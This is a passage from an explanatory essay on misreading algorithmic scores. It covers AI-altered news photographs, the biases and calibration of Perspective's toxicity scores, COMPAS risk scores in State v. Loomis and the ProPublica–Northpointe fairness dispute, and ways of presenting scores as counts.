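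Getting photographs from a trusted supplier doesn't guarantee that they are real either. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran after suspecting that AI had altered some of them. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, trace the problem to an Iranian agency, SalamPix, whose pictures had passed through several photo agencies to Der Spiegel and to DW itself. DW's fact-checkers found signs of AI by zooming in. One street scene had meaningless writing on a wall, and a gunman in another picture wore two different shoes. DW receives about 140,000 agency images a day, so its staff can't examine each one this way. An automatic scan could help them choose which to examine, but at a false positive rate of 1% it would flag up to 1,400 real photographs every day.

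## Perspective's toxicity scores in news stories and policy arguments

Unlike who wrote an essay or took a photograph, whether an online comment is toxic depends on who reads it, so software that scores toxicity has to predict people's opinions. The best-known tool of this kind is Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Newspapers used it to help moderate comments, while journalists, campaigners and political scientists used it to compare states, politicians and social groups.

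### From raters to a score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), crowd workers created the training data by rating comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, without seeing the surrounding conversation. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". ModsysML's *Google*, a page that reproduces Jigsaw's notes for developers, describes a simpler procedure in which 3 to 10 raters tag each comment as toxic or not, and the share who tag it as toxic becomes its label.

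Jigsaw then trained a neural network to predict these labels. The software converts each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and the network learns which words and combinations go with high labels. It scores each comment separately. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters, so abuse after that point doesn't affect the score.

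Perspective's score for a new comment is meant to estimate the share of readers who would call it toxic. Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, gives the example of a 0.8 score for "You are an idiot", which indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores match agreement among raters. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, far more than on most real forums. If 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment in that collection is toxic, the same score means a 31% chance on a forum where one comment in ten is toxic. Jigsaw intended the score to mean the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, but anyone who relies on it for a particular site should check a sample with people who read that site.

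Jigsaw's notes also give the middle of the scale two meanings. They describe scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain, but a forecast of 0.5 should mean that readers would split evenly on whether the comment is toxic. A moderator can't tell from the score whether readers would disagree about the comment or the model couldn't classify it reliably.

### A 0.8 beside a 0.4

If Perspective accurately scores one comment on a local news site 0.8 and another 0.4, twice as many readers would call the first one toxic, but that doesn't make it twice as toxic. For example, ten people might rate each comment from 0 (harmless) to 3 (vile). The first comment calls the mayor an idiot, and eight people give it one point while two give it none. The second is a veiled threat. Four people recognize the threat and give the comment three points, while the other six miss the allusion and give it none. The first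 comment gets 8 points in total and the second gets 12, so the second is more severe by these ratings even though its Perspective score is half as high.

MIT Technology Review gives the example "You should be made into a lamp", which alludes to claims that lampshades were made from the skin of concentration camp victims. Readers who don't know of those claims may find the sentence merely odd.

The score doesn't measure intent either. According to Quartz, the writer and former Google engineer David Auerbach got a score of 93% for a birthday greeting that used an expletive to tell a friend how much he was loved. A site that allows swearing would have no reason to remove the greeting. A site's rules may also ban things that few readers would call toxic, such as advertising or posting someone's address.

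### "I am a gay black woman"

In August 2017 Wired ranked American states by the toxicity of their online comments, and Vermont came out worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, tried some simple sentences on Perspective. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% and that "I am a man" scored as the least toxic.

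An 87% score is a prediction that nearly nine in ten readers would call the sentence rude or unreasonable, which is plainly wrong. The comparison is also a better counter-test than most of those in the Colombian dispute, because both sentences have the same harmless form and differ only in the identity they mention. The gap between their scores therefore shows what the model was responding to. Auerbach found the same kind of error in other phrases, with "Jews are human" scoring 72% and "garbage truck" scoring 78%.

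Perspective has also scored some prejudiced comments too low. A reporter whose article is archived by the AI Incident Database entered "Jews control the banks and the media" and got a toxicity score of 10%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a comment is harmless, especially if it expresses prejudice in polite words.

Each website decides what to do with a Perspective score, so readers couldn't tell from an 87% alone what would happen to a real comment. Fortune (2017) nevertheless concluded that the moderation tool would probably bury any comment containing the phrase. The Coral Project, which makes commenting software, set its Perspective plug-in to reject comments scoring above 0.8 unless the publisher changed the setting. The plug-in would have rejected the phrase by default, but a site with a threshold of 0.9 would have published it. A longer comment containing the phrase could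 also have a different score from the phrase alone.

In its notes, Jigsaw attributes the problem to the training data. Words such as "gay", "black", "muslim" and "woman" appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments, because people abuse those groups so often, and the network treated the words themselves as signs of abuse. According to Rieder and Skop, the company's researchers listed 51 identity terms, put them into template sentences to measure the bias, and then added Wikipedia articles containing those terms to the training data as examples of harmless text. For example, if 600 of 1,000 training comments containing a word are toxic, and the rate for all comments is 10%, adding 5,000 harmless passages with that word lowers its rate to 10%.

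This method works only for words that someone has thought to list. Jigsaw also ran a public competition to reduce the bias, and Hartmann and colleagues credit the company with openness that is rare among commercial providers.

In a later test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 3%. Neither score would cross a normal moderation threshold. Because the sentences differ from West's, the drop from 87% to 32% doesn't measure how much Jigsaw's changes helped. AlgorithmWatch also found that the bias varied by language. A sentence ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

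Conservatives used the scores to make a different complaint. Infowars' *Google Robo-Tool Flags Conservative Comments as "Toxic"* (2017) alleged a built-in bias against conservative and libertarian views. A list of high-scoring conservative comments can't show this, because insults aimed at conservatives score highly too. Auerbach found that "Donald Trump is a meretricious buffoon" scored 85%. A fair test would use pairs of comments that are equally rude and differ only in their politics.

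### Drag queens, dialect and the raters

In 2019 InternetLab, a Brazilian research center, used Perspective to score tweets by contestants from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* and by prominent white nationalists. The drag queens' average toxicity scores ranged from about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' from about 21% to 29%, so some drag queens scored higher than every white nationalist in the comparison. Drag performers often trade mock insults and use words such as "bitch" affectionately, and white nationalists can promote racism without using rude words.

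InternetLab used the result to warn against letting software remove posts by itself, and the study is good evidence for that warning. The study doesn't show that Perspective would have silenced the drag queens and spared the white nationalists. Removal would depend on how many of an account's tweets scored above 80% or 90%, which can't be worked out from an average of 38%.

The same year, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined labeled tweets used to train such classifiers. Raters' toxicity labels correlated with markers of African American English, and classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Raters were less likely to call the tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. When Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw about giving raters more context of this kind, Jigsaw's representative, Keyserling,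 replied that "context really matters" and that the company considered it when structuring its data.

Dialect bias is harder to fix than the errors West found. Hardly anyone would call "I am a gay black woman" toxic, so its 87% score was a bad prediction of how people would rate it. But if most raters misread a friendly greeting in African American English, a high score may correctly predict what similar raters would say. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the score would still reflect the misunderstanding. Fixing the bias requires different raters, or raters who know more about the speaker.

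Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that these problems persisted. Researchers reported high scores for African American English, LGBTQ content and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and found that Perspective missed implied hatred. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Jigsaw didn't publish who its raters were, so outsiders can measure these gaps but can't establish whether they come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

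### The most toxic state in America

Wired's ranking of states used 92 million comments that almost 2 million people posted over 16 months through Disqus, a commenting service for websites. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reported that Disqus counted 12.2% of comments from Vermont as toxic, the highest share of any state, and 4.7% from neighboring New Hampshire, the lowest. These figures are shares of comments, not average toxicity scores, so they depend on the cutoff Disqus used to count a comment as toxic.

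VTDigger ran a day's worth of its readers' comments through Perspective. The average score was 24.8%, with 15.3% of comments scoring above 50% and 1.8% above 90%. A headline writer could have used the same comments to report a toxicity of 25%, 15% or 2%. If the scores were accurate, the average would mean that a randomly picked reader would call a randomly picked comment toxic about a quarter of the time, not that a quarter of the comments were toxic.

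West raised two further objections in Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017). Vermont has only about 600,000 people, so a few unusual residents can change its percentage, and small states often appear at the top or bottom of such lists. The same problem appears in Wired's figures for cities, where Park Forest, Illinois, came out as the most toxic, with 34% hostile comments, but two people had written 99% of those. If those two wrote no other comments, only about 0.5% of everyone else's were hostile, far below the figure for New Hampshire.

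The other objection was that Vermonters might simply talk more about difficult subjects. Suppose people in two states are equally polite, and the software wrongly flags 30% of comments about race or sexuality and 3% of all others. If those subjects make up 10% of comments in one state and 30% in the other, the software flags 5.7% of comments in the first state and 11.1% in the second. The second state appears about twice as toxic because its residents discuss different subjects. Nobody outside Wired could test whether this explained Vermont's result, because Wired refused to release the data.

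Cowboy State Daily's *Report Says Wyoming Is Most Toxic State on Twitter* (2021) describes a similar ranking, based on another company's tool, whose order changed from day to day. Wyoming had been in the top ten one week and was lower by Monday, when Delaware led. A state's manners don't change that fast, so a single day's ranking is weak evidence of them. Kristen Landreville, a professor at the University of Wyoming, looked at the tweets the company had labeled toxic and thought some were merely disagreeable.

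### When an average is valid

If the scores were accurate, an average would have a clear meaning, as in VTDigger's test. They aren't, but a comparison can survive errors that affect both groups equally:

measured gap = true gap + difference between the groups' average errors

If Perspective scores every comment 10 points too high, the errors cancel when two averages are compared, and the gap between them is still right. This makes some comparisons much safer than others. A newspaper might compare the comments on its politics pages in the month before and the month after it began requiring real names. The readers, the language and most of the subjects would be similar, so the errors probably would be too. But the errors depend on vocabulary, and drag queens and white nationalists use different words, so a gap between their averages may be almost entirely error.

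The average also hides how the scores are spread. One politician's 100 posts might all score 0.30, while another has 95 posts at 0.05 and five at 0.95. Their averages are 0.30 and 0.095. Ranking by average would make the first politician look about three times as toxic, although only the second wrote anything most readers would call toxic. Someone interested in abuse should count the high-scoring posts and then read them.

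Perspective has done poorly in tests on political text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared its scores for tweets by members of Congress with people's judgments of whether the tweets were uncivil. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33 out of a possible 1. A tool would get that score if, for example, a third of its flags were right and it caught a third of the uncivil tweets. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of news and found such models inadequate for measuring incivility there, partly because words common in the news, especially names of social groups, were associated with high scores.

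Some studies of politicians' language may still be useful despite these results, but researchers need to show that Perspective's errors are similar across the parties or platforms they compare. They could check this by having people who don't know the scores rate a few hundred posts from each group. To address some of these problems, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained their own detector, which did better than Perspective on a standard test, and analyzed 89.6 million tweets by user and by topic. This helps to distinguish people who are hostile about everything from people who discuss subjects that tend to make people hostile.

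Perspective scores from different dates may not be comparable, because Jigsaw updated its models without always telling users. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used a newer version to rescore a well-known collection of text prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Anyone who had compared old scores from one platform with new scores from another could have reported a large drop in toxicity that came from the model update. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 AI models in a ranking by toxicity.

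### Jigsaw's advice

Jigsaw advised against several of these uses. In its notes, it suggests that social scientists studying harassment try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and have a person review the rest. For filtering AI training text, Jigsaw recommends 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias.

They also list two uses to avoid. The first is fully automated moderation, because "the models make too many errors", according to Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research project behind Perspective. The Coral Project's plug-in rejected comments above its threshold, which went against this advice unless a moderator reviewed the rejections. The second use to avoid is "character judgement". The models score single comments and aren't intended to detect anything about the person who wrote them, so a table that ranks politicians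 or account holders by average toxicity comes close to this use.

Perspective was useful when people used it as Jigsaw recommended. Hartmann and colleagues report that it detected hate speech very poorly in real-world tests but still beat the models that academics had built. A moderator with 5,000 comments to read is better off with a rough ordering by score than with none, and can correct the mistakes at the top of the list.

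### The end of the service

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another tool. It stopped accepting new requests in February. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool.

After that date, nobody will be able to check a published score by running the same sentence or tweets through Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets for comparison, and have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and its instructions to raters. Switching to Detoxify, a popular open alternative, won't remove the old biases, because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions. They warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever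 the author's tone or intent.

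## COMPAS risk scores in sentencing

Unlike a toxicity score, which anyone can dispute by reading the comment, a defendant's risk score is about something that hasn't happened yet. If a judge sends the person to prison because of the score, nobody will find out what they would have done otherwise.

The best-known tool of this kind in American courts is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe developed it in 1998 to help corrections staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Staff fill in a questionnaire from the person's criminal file and an interview. The software then reports the person's needs, such as housing or addiction treatment, and draws a bar chart of three risks, each on a scale from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a violent crime.

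### A rank among other offenders

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the example of a person who scores 4, who looks less risky than 60% of the comparison group and riskier than 30%. By the same logic, someone who scores 8 looks riskier than 70% of the group. If hardly anyone in the group reoffended, that person's chance of reoffending could be far below 80%.

Northpointe built its comparison groups from more than 30,000 assessments, done in 2004 and 2005, of people in prison, in jail, on probation and on parole. An agency's choice of group can change a person's score. Suppose a man's answers rank him above 75% of people on probation but only 45% of prisoners. He scores 8 when compared with people on probation, which COMPAS labels "high", and 5 when compared with prisoners, which it labels "medium".

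When COMPAS rankings fit the local population, each score from 1 to 10 should cover about a tenth of that population. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, found this pattern among people on probation outside New York City. In Broward County, Florida, about 20% of defendants scored 1, so a score of 1 did not mean that a defendant ranked in the bottom tenth locally.

The guide describes the crudest reading of the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good" and recommends it only as a starting point. A judge with a few minutes for each presentence report may not read the chart any more closely than that.

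### What the scores meant in Broward County

The most-studied COMPAS data come from Broward County. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. The table compares the actual results with those implied by misreading a score as a percentage.

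| COMPAS score | Misread as a percentage | Faced new charges within two years | After a rough correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 37% | 29% |
| 4 | 40% | 43% | 35% |
| 5–7 (medium) | 50–70% | 55% | 46% |
| 8–10 (high) | 80–100% | 75% | 67% |

The first four rows follow from error rates for 7,214 defendants in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a teaching text from Elements of Data Science. The last two come from *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in which Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp looked only at black and white defendants.

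The mistaken reading makes someone with a score of 1 look safer than they are and someone with a 9 look more dangerous. The labels can mislead too, since about a third of the defendants whom COMPAS rated "low" faced new charges and a quarter of those it rated "high" did not.

The last column corrects for a mistake in the data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says that one of ProPublica's main analyses included only people with two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied this rule only to people without new charges. That left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so the correction assumes that each group's scores stay the same and changes only the base rate.

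A COMPAS rating is also much weaker evidence than a flag from one of the better AI detectors. In Flores and colleagues' figures, COMPAS rated 32% of the people who were later rearrested as high risk, and 10% of the others. A "high" rating multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 3.3, while a Turnitin flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 179, on the company's own figures. If only 20% of defendants in another county reoffended, a "high" rating would mean a 45% chance of reoffending.

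All these rates count charges or arrests, not crimes. Many crimes never lead to a charge, and which ones do depends partly on where police patrol and whom prosecutors decide to charge.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

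The presentence report put Loomis at high risk on all three COMPAS scores and included a warning that the scores weren't meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge, Scott Horne, that Loomis's high risk of violence and of reoffending should help determine the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, and because Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend", though COMPAS has no "extremely high" category. Horne sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

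A "high risk of violence" score is especially easy to misread. In Broward County, 45% of people with a high violence score were arrested for a violent offense within two years, so most were not. The score also doesn't show that someone has been violent before. Wisconsin's corrections department notes that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will score medium or high even if they have never committed a violent offense.

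Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three:

- He said he couldn't check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report and argue that the score was wrong.
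- He said the score was based on groups, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought it useful as one factor among several.
- He said COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, and that he hadn't shown that Horne relied on his sex.

The first answer is only partly convincing. Loomis could have noticed if someone had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, but he couldn't have worked out how much the mistake raised his score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to reconstruct parts of the formula from public data, suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed.

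The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give reasons other than the score that support the sentence. These limits are hard to keep apart, because a judge who decides, partly based on a score, that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has in practice decided to imprison them.

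Loomis's sentence stood, largely because Horne had said at a later hearing that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and it can't be tested. He may well have been right, since he had several other reasons for the sentence. But a judge can become more certain after seeing a score that agrees with an earlier impression, without noticing how much the score contributed. Horne described the score as reinforcing his other findings.

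In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and worried that the ruling could be misread because the majority had used the words interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also writing separately, said the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and received few answers. She called the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

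### The five cautions

The court required every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use. It also said the report should tell judges that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
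- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five are reasonable, but none includes a number. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be unreliable, but not whether people with that score reoffended 30% or 75% of the time. One judge might ignore the score, while another might still treat "high" as near certainty.

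It is also easy to be too cautious about applying group rates to individuals. If 75 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffended, and a judge knows only that a defendant has that score, 75% is a fair estimate of that defendant's chance of reoffending. The estimate should change when the judge learns something the questionnaire missed, such as a serious illness. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases for reasons like this.

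There is little direct evidence on whether the cautions change sentences. Finding out would require comparing similar cases with and without them. Loomis's own case isn't encouraging, because his report already contained a warning against using the score to decide on prison, yet both the prosecutor and the judge cited the score in that decision.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that it wasn't. Both could support their case with the same data from Broward County. The figures below treat a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend.

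| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who faced no new charges, share rated medium or high | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Of those who faced new charges, share rated low | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Of those rated medium or high, share who faced new charges | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica emphasized the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have received a medium or high score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe emphasized that a score means about the same thing for both groups. For example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a 2016 paper on the mathematics of the dispute, also found that COMPAS scores were close to meeting this standard.

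A reader could easily misremember the 45% in the first row as the share of black defendants with medium or high scores who did not reoffend. That share was 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the mistake reverses which group had the higher share.

Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation. They also objected to combining "medium" with "high" scores. When they counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio between the rates rose from about two to one to nearly three to one, so a critic of COMPAS could also cite their figures.

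Some people concluded that black defendants' higher average scores reflected real differences in the likelihood of reoffending. The data can't fully support this because they record arrests rather than crimes. If police were quicker to arrest black people for the same behavior, a score of 7 would correspond to less actual crime for black defendants than for white defendants, even though both groups were rearrested at the same rate.

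The legal scholar and criminologist Hamilton (2019) analyzed the exchange as a conflict over language, in which each side's choice of which error to measure was one of its strategies. Which error matters also depends on who is asking. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to label them dangerous anyway.

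### Why both measures can't be equal

Changing the software can't fully satisfy both sides. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and half of the first group reoffend but only 30% of the second do. In the first two columns of figures, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. The last column shows the second group after someone has adjusted the tool to give it the same false positive rate as the first.

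| | Group A | Group B | Group B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Will reoffend, and flagged | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Won't reoffend, but flagged | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% | 40% |

The flags in groups A and B are equally reliable, but people in group A who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one. The adjustment makes that risk equal, and now a flag in group B is wrong most of the time. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) derives this constraint for any tool and any pair of groups. With p for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, it is:

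false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are never wrong, which has no false positives in either group, and a tool that never catches anyone.

In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges within two years. Elements of Data Science calculates from these data that giving both groups the same error rates would require a high-risk threshold of about 3.2 for white defendants and 5.1 for black defendants. At those thresholds, about 55% of the white defendants labeled high risk would reoffend, compared with 66% of the black defendants. Many people would also call it unfair that a white defendant who scored 4 would count as high risk while a black defendant who scored 5 would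 not.

COMPAS did not treat men and women alike by Northpointe's own standard. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk in Broward County reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women. Northpointe has a separate version for women, which the county didn't use. Ranking each person against others of the same sex, as Wisconsin's lawyers said their state did, wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Women on average reoffend less, so a woman who scores 8 among women may still be less likely to reoffend than a man who scores 8 among men, and a judge comparing their scores would not see that difference.

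### 26% violent, 74% not violent

People can make different decisions from the same correct probability depending on how it is worded. In a 2011 experiment, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked participants whether to commit a person to a psychiatric hospital involuntarily, based on a risk estimate. Participants generally chose commitment when the estimate was worded as a 26% probability of violence, but release when it was worded as the equivalent 74% probability of no violence. The effect was strongest for moderate risks, where the right decision is least obvious.

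People can also make different decisions when the same risk is given as a count instead of a percentage. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When clinicians were told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they were told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The count may make people picture 20 violent patients. Counts help people use base rates, as the medical-test problems showed, but they can also make a risk feel larger.

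Words such as "high" are even more open to interpretation. In a 2008 study, Zoe Hilton and colleagues found that forensic clinicians disagreed widely about what such terms meant. COMPAS gives judges both a word and a number, but the number is a rank, not a probability of rearrest. Someone who would commit a patient at a 26% risk of violence might be surprised that 32% of Broward defendants rated "low" were rearrested, although those arrests were for any offense, not only violent ones.

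A prosecutor can say that three out of four people in a defendant's high-risk group reoffend, and the defense can reply that one in four doesn't. Hearing both statements gives a judge some protection against being swayed by the wording. Horne heard neither, because the chart didn't contain those figures.

### The case that judges do worse alone

Judges without a risk score still have to estimate whether a defendant is dangerous, so scores should be compared with those unaided estimates. Flores and colleagues consider it settled that statistical tools predict reoffending better than professional judgment alone, citing research going back to 1954. They don't endorse using such tools at sentencing, but argue that abandoning them would be unethical if the alternative is subjective judgment.

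Studies of bail decisions support part of this defense. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could have reduced the number of people jailed before trial in New York City by up to 42% without increasing crime. They used their own algorithm rather than COMPAS and assumed that judges would follow it.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, the specialist who examined the disputed war photographs, tested COMPAS against ordinary people in 2018. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, including their age, sex, charge and criminal record. On average, participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The majority answer from 20 people about each defendant was right 67% of the time. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about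 as well as COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson had cited a similar finding in the Loomis case, about a model that used only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) disputed Dressel and Farid's claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. The company wrote that most of the 137 items measure needs and play no part in the risk score. It also objected that Dressel and Farid hadn't tested their work on an independent sample. The correction about inputs is useful for anyone who thinks a long questionnaire must produce a sophisticated prediction, but it doesn't make COMPAS more accurate. Independent testing matters if a court wants to use the two-factor formula elsewhere.

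A more serious limitation of the experiment is that participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, while judges rarely do, and never for the people they keep in prison. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, people did about as well as the algorithm when they got this feedback but worse when they didn't. That favors the tools, because real sentencing is closer to the version without feedback.

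People don't necessarily predict better when they use a tool that predicts better than they do. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to estimate defendants' risk, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. Those who saw it did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. People in Loconte's experiment likewise did worse than an accurate lie detector whose answers they could have copied. Green and Chen's participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The algorithm's estimates raised their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones, so the way people respond to a tool can widen a racial gap.

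Real judges also seem to use scores selectively. In a 2024 paper, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores at sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky.

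In an experiment published in 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the result of a tool other than COMPAS, the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the tool's recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge. This is evidence that algorithms don't always outperform judges, though it concerns one county and a short period before trial.

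The leniency toward young defendants in Virginia may be justified. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 in Broward County were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high COMPAS score, after adjusting for their records and other factors. Young people do reoffend more often, so a risk tool should take age into account. But many judges consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who treats a high score as a measure of bad character will punish the younger defendant more harshly because of their age.

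## Displays that keep a score from being read as a verdict

The judge and the prosecutor in Eric Loomis's case used his COMPAS scores when they discussed prison, despite a written warning. Companies and institutions can also change the display, for example by replacing the percentage with a word, highlighted passages, or a count of right and wrong flags. Psychologists have compared some of these formats for 30 years, mostly for medical tests rather than AI detectors.

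### Counting flags

The university that checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, used a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A report could give the instructor those percentages or state, "Of 99 essays flagged like this one, AI wrote 90 and people wrote 9." Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies, because they come from following one group of cases and so preserve its base rate.

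Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that natural frequencies help because they leave less to calculate. From the percentages, the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay is:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 91%

Using the counts, the share of flagged items that are true positives is 90 / (90 + 9), or about 91%. The counts already include the base rate, so a reader can't forget to account for it.

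Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested whether people reason better with counts than with percentages by giving 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women with positive mammograms, or about 8%, have breast cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if the number was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when they got percentages and 46% when they got counts.

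Later studies still find that people reason better with counts than with percentages, but the advantage is smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) confirmed it in a meta-analysis of 30 papers, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the averages from that analysis as 24% correct with counts and 4% with percentages. They found that many people who failed had converted the counts back into percentages, possibly because schools teach probability with percentages. In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that counts mainly helped those who scored high on a numeracy test.

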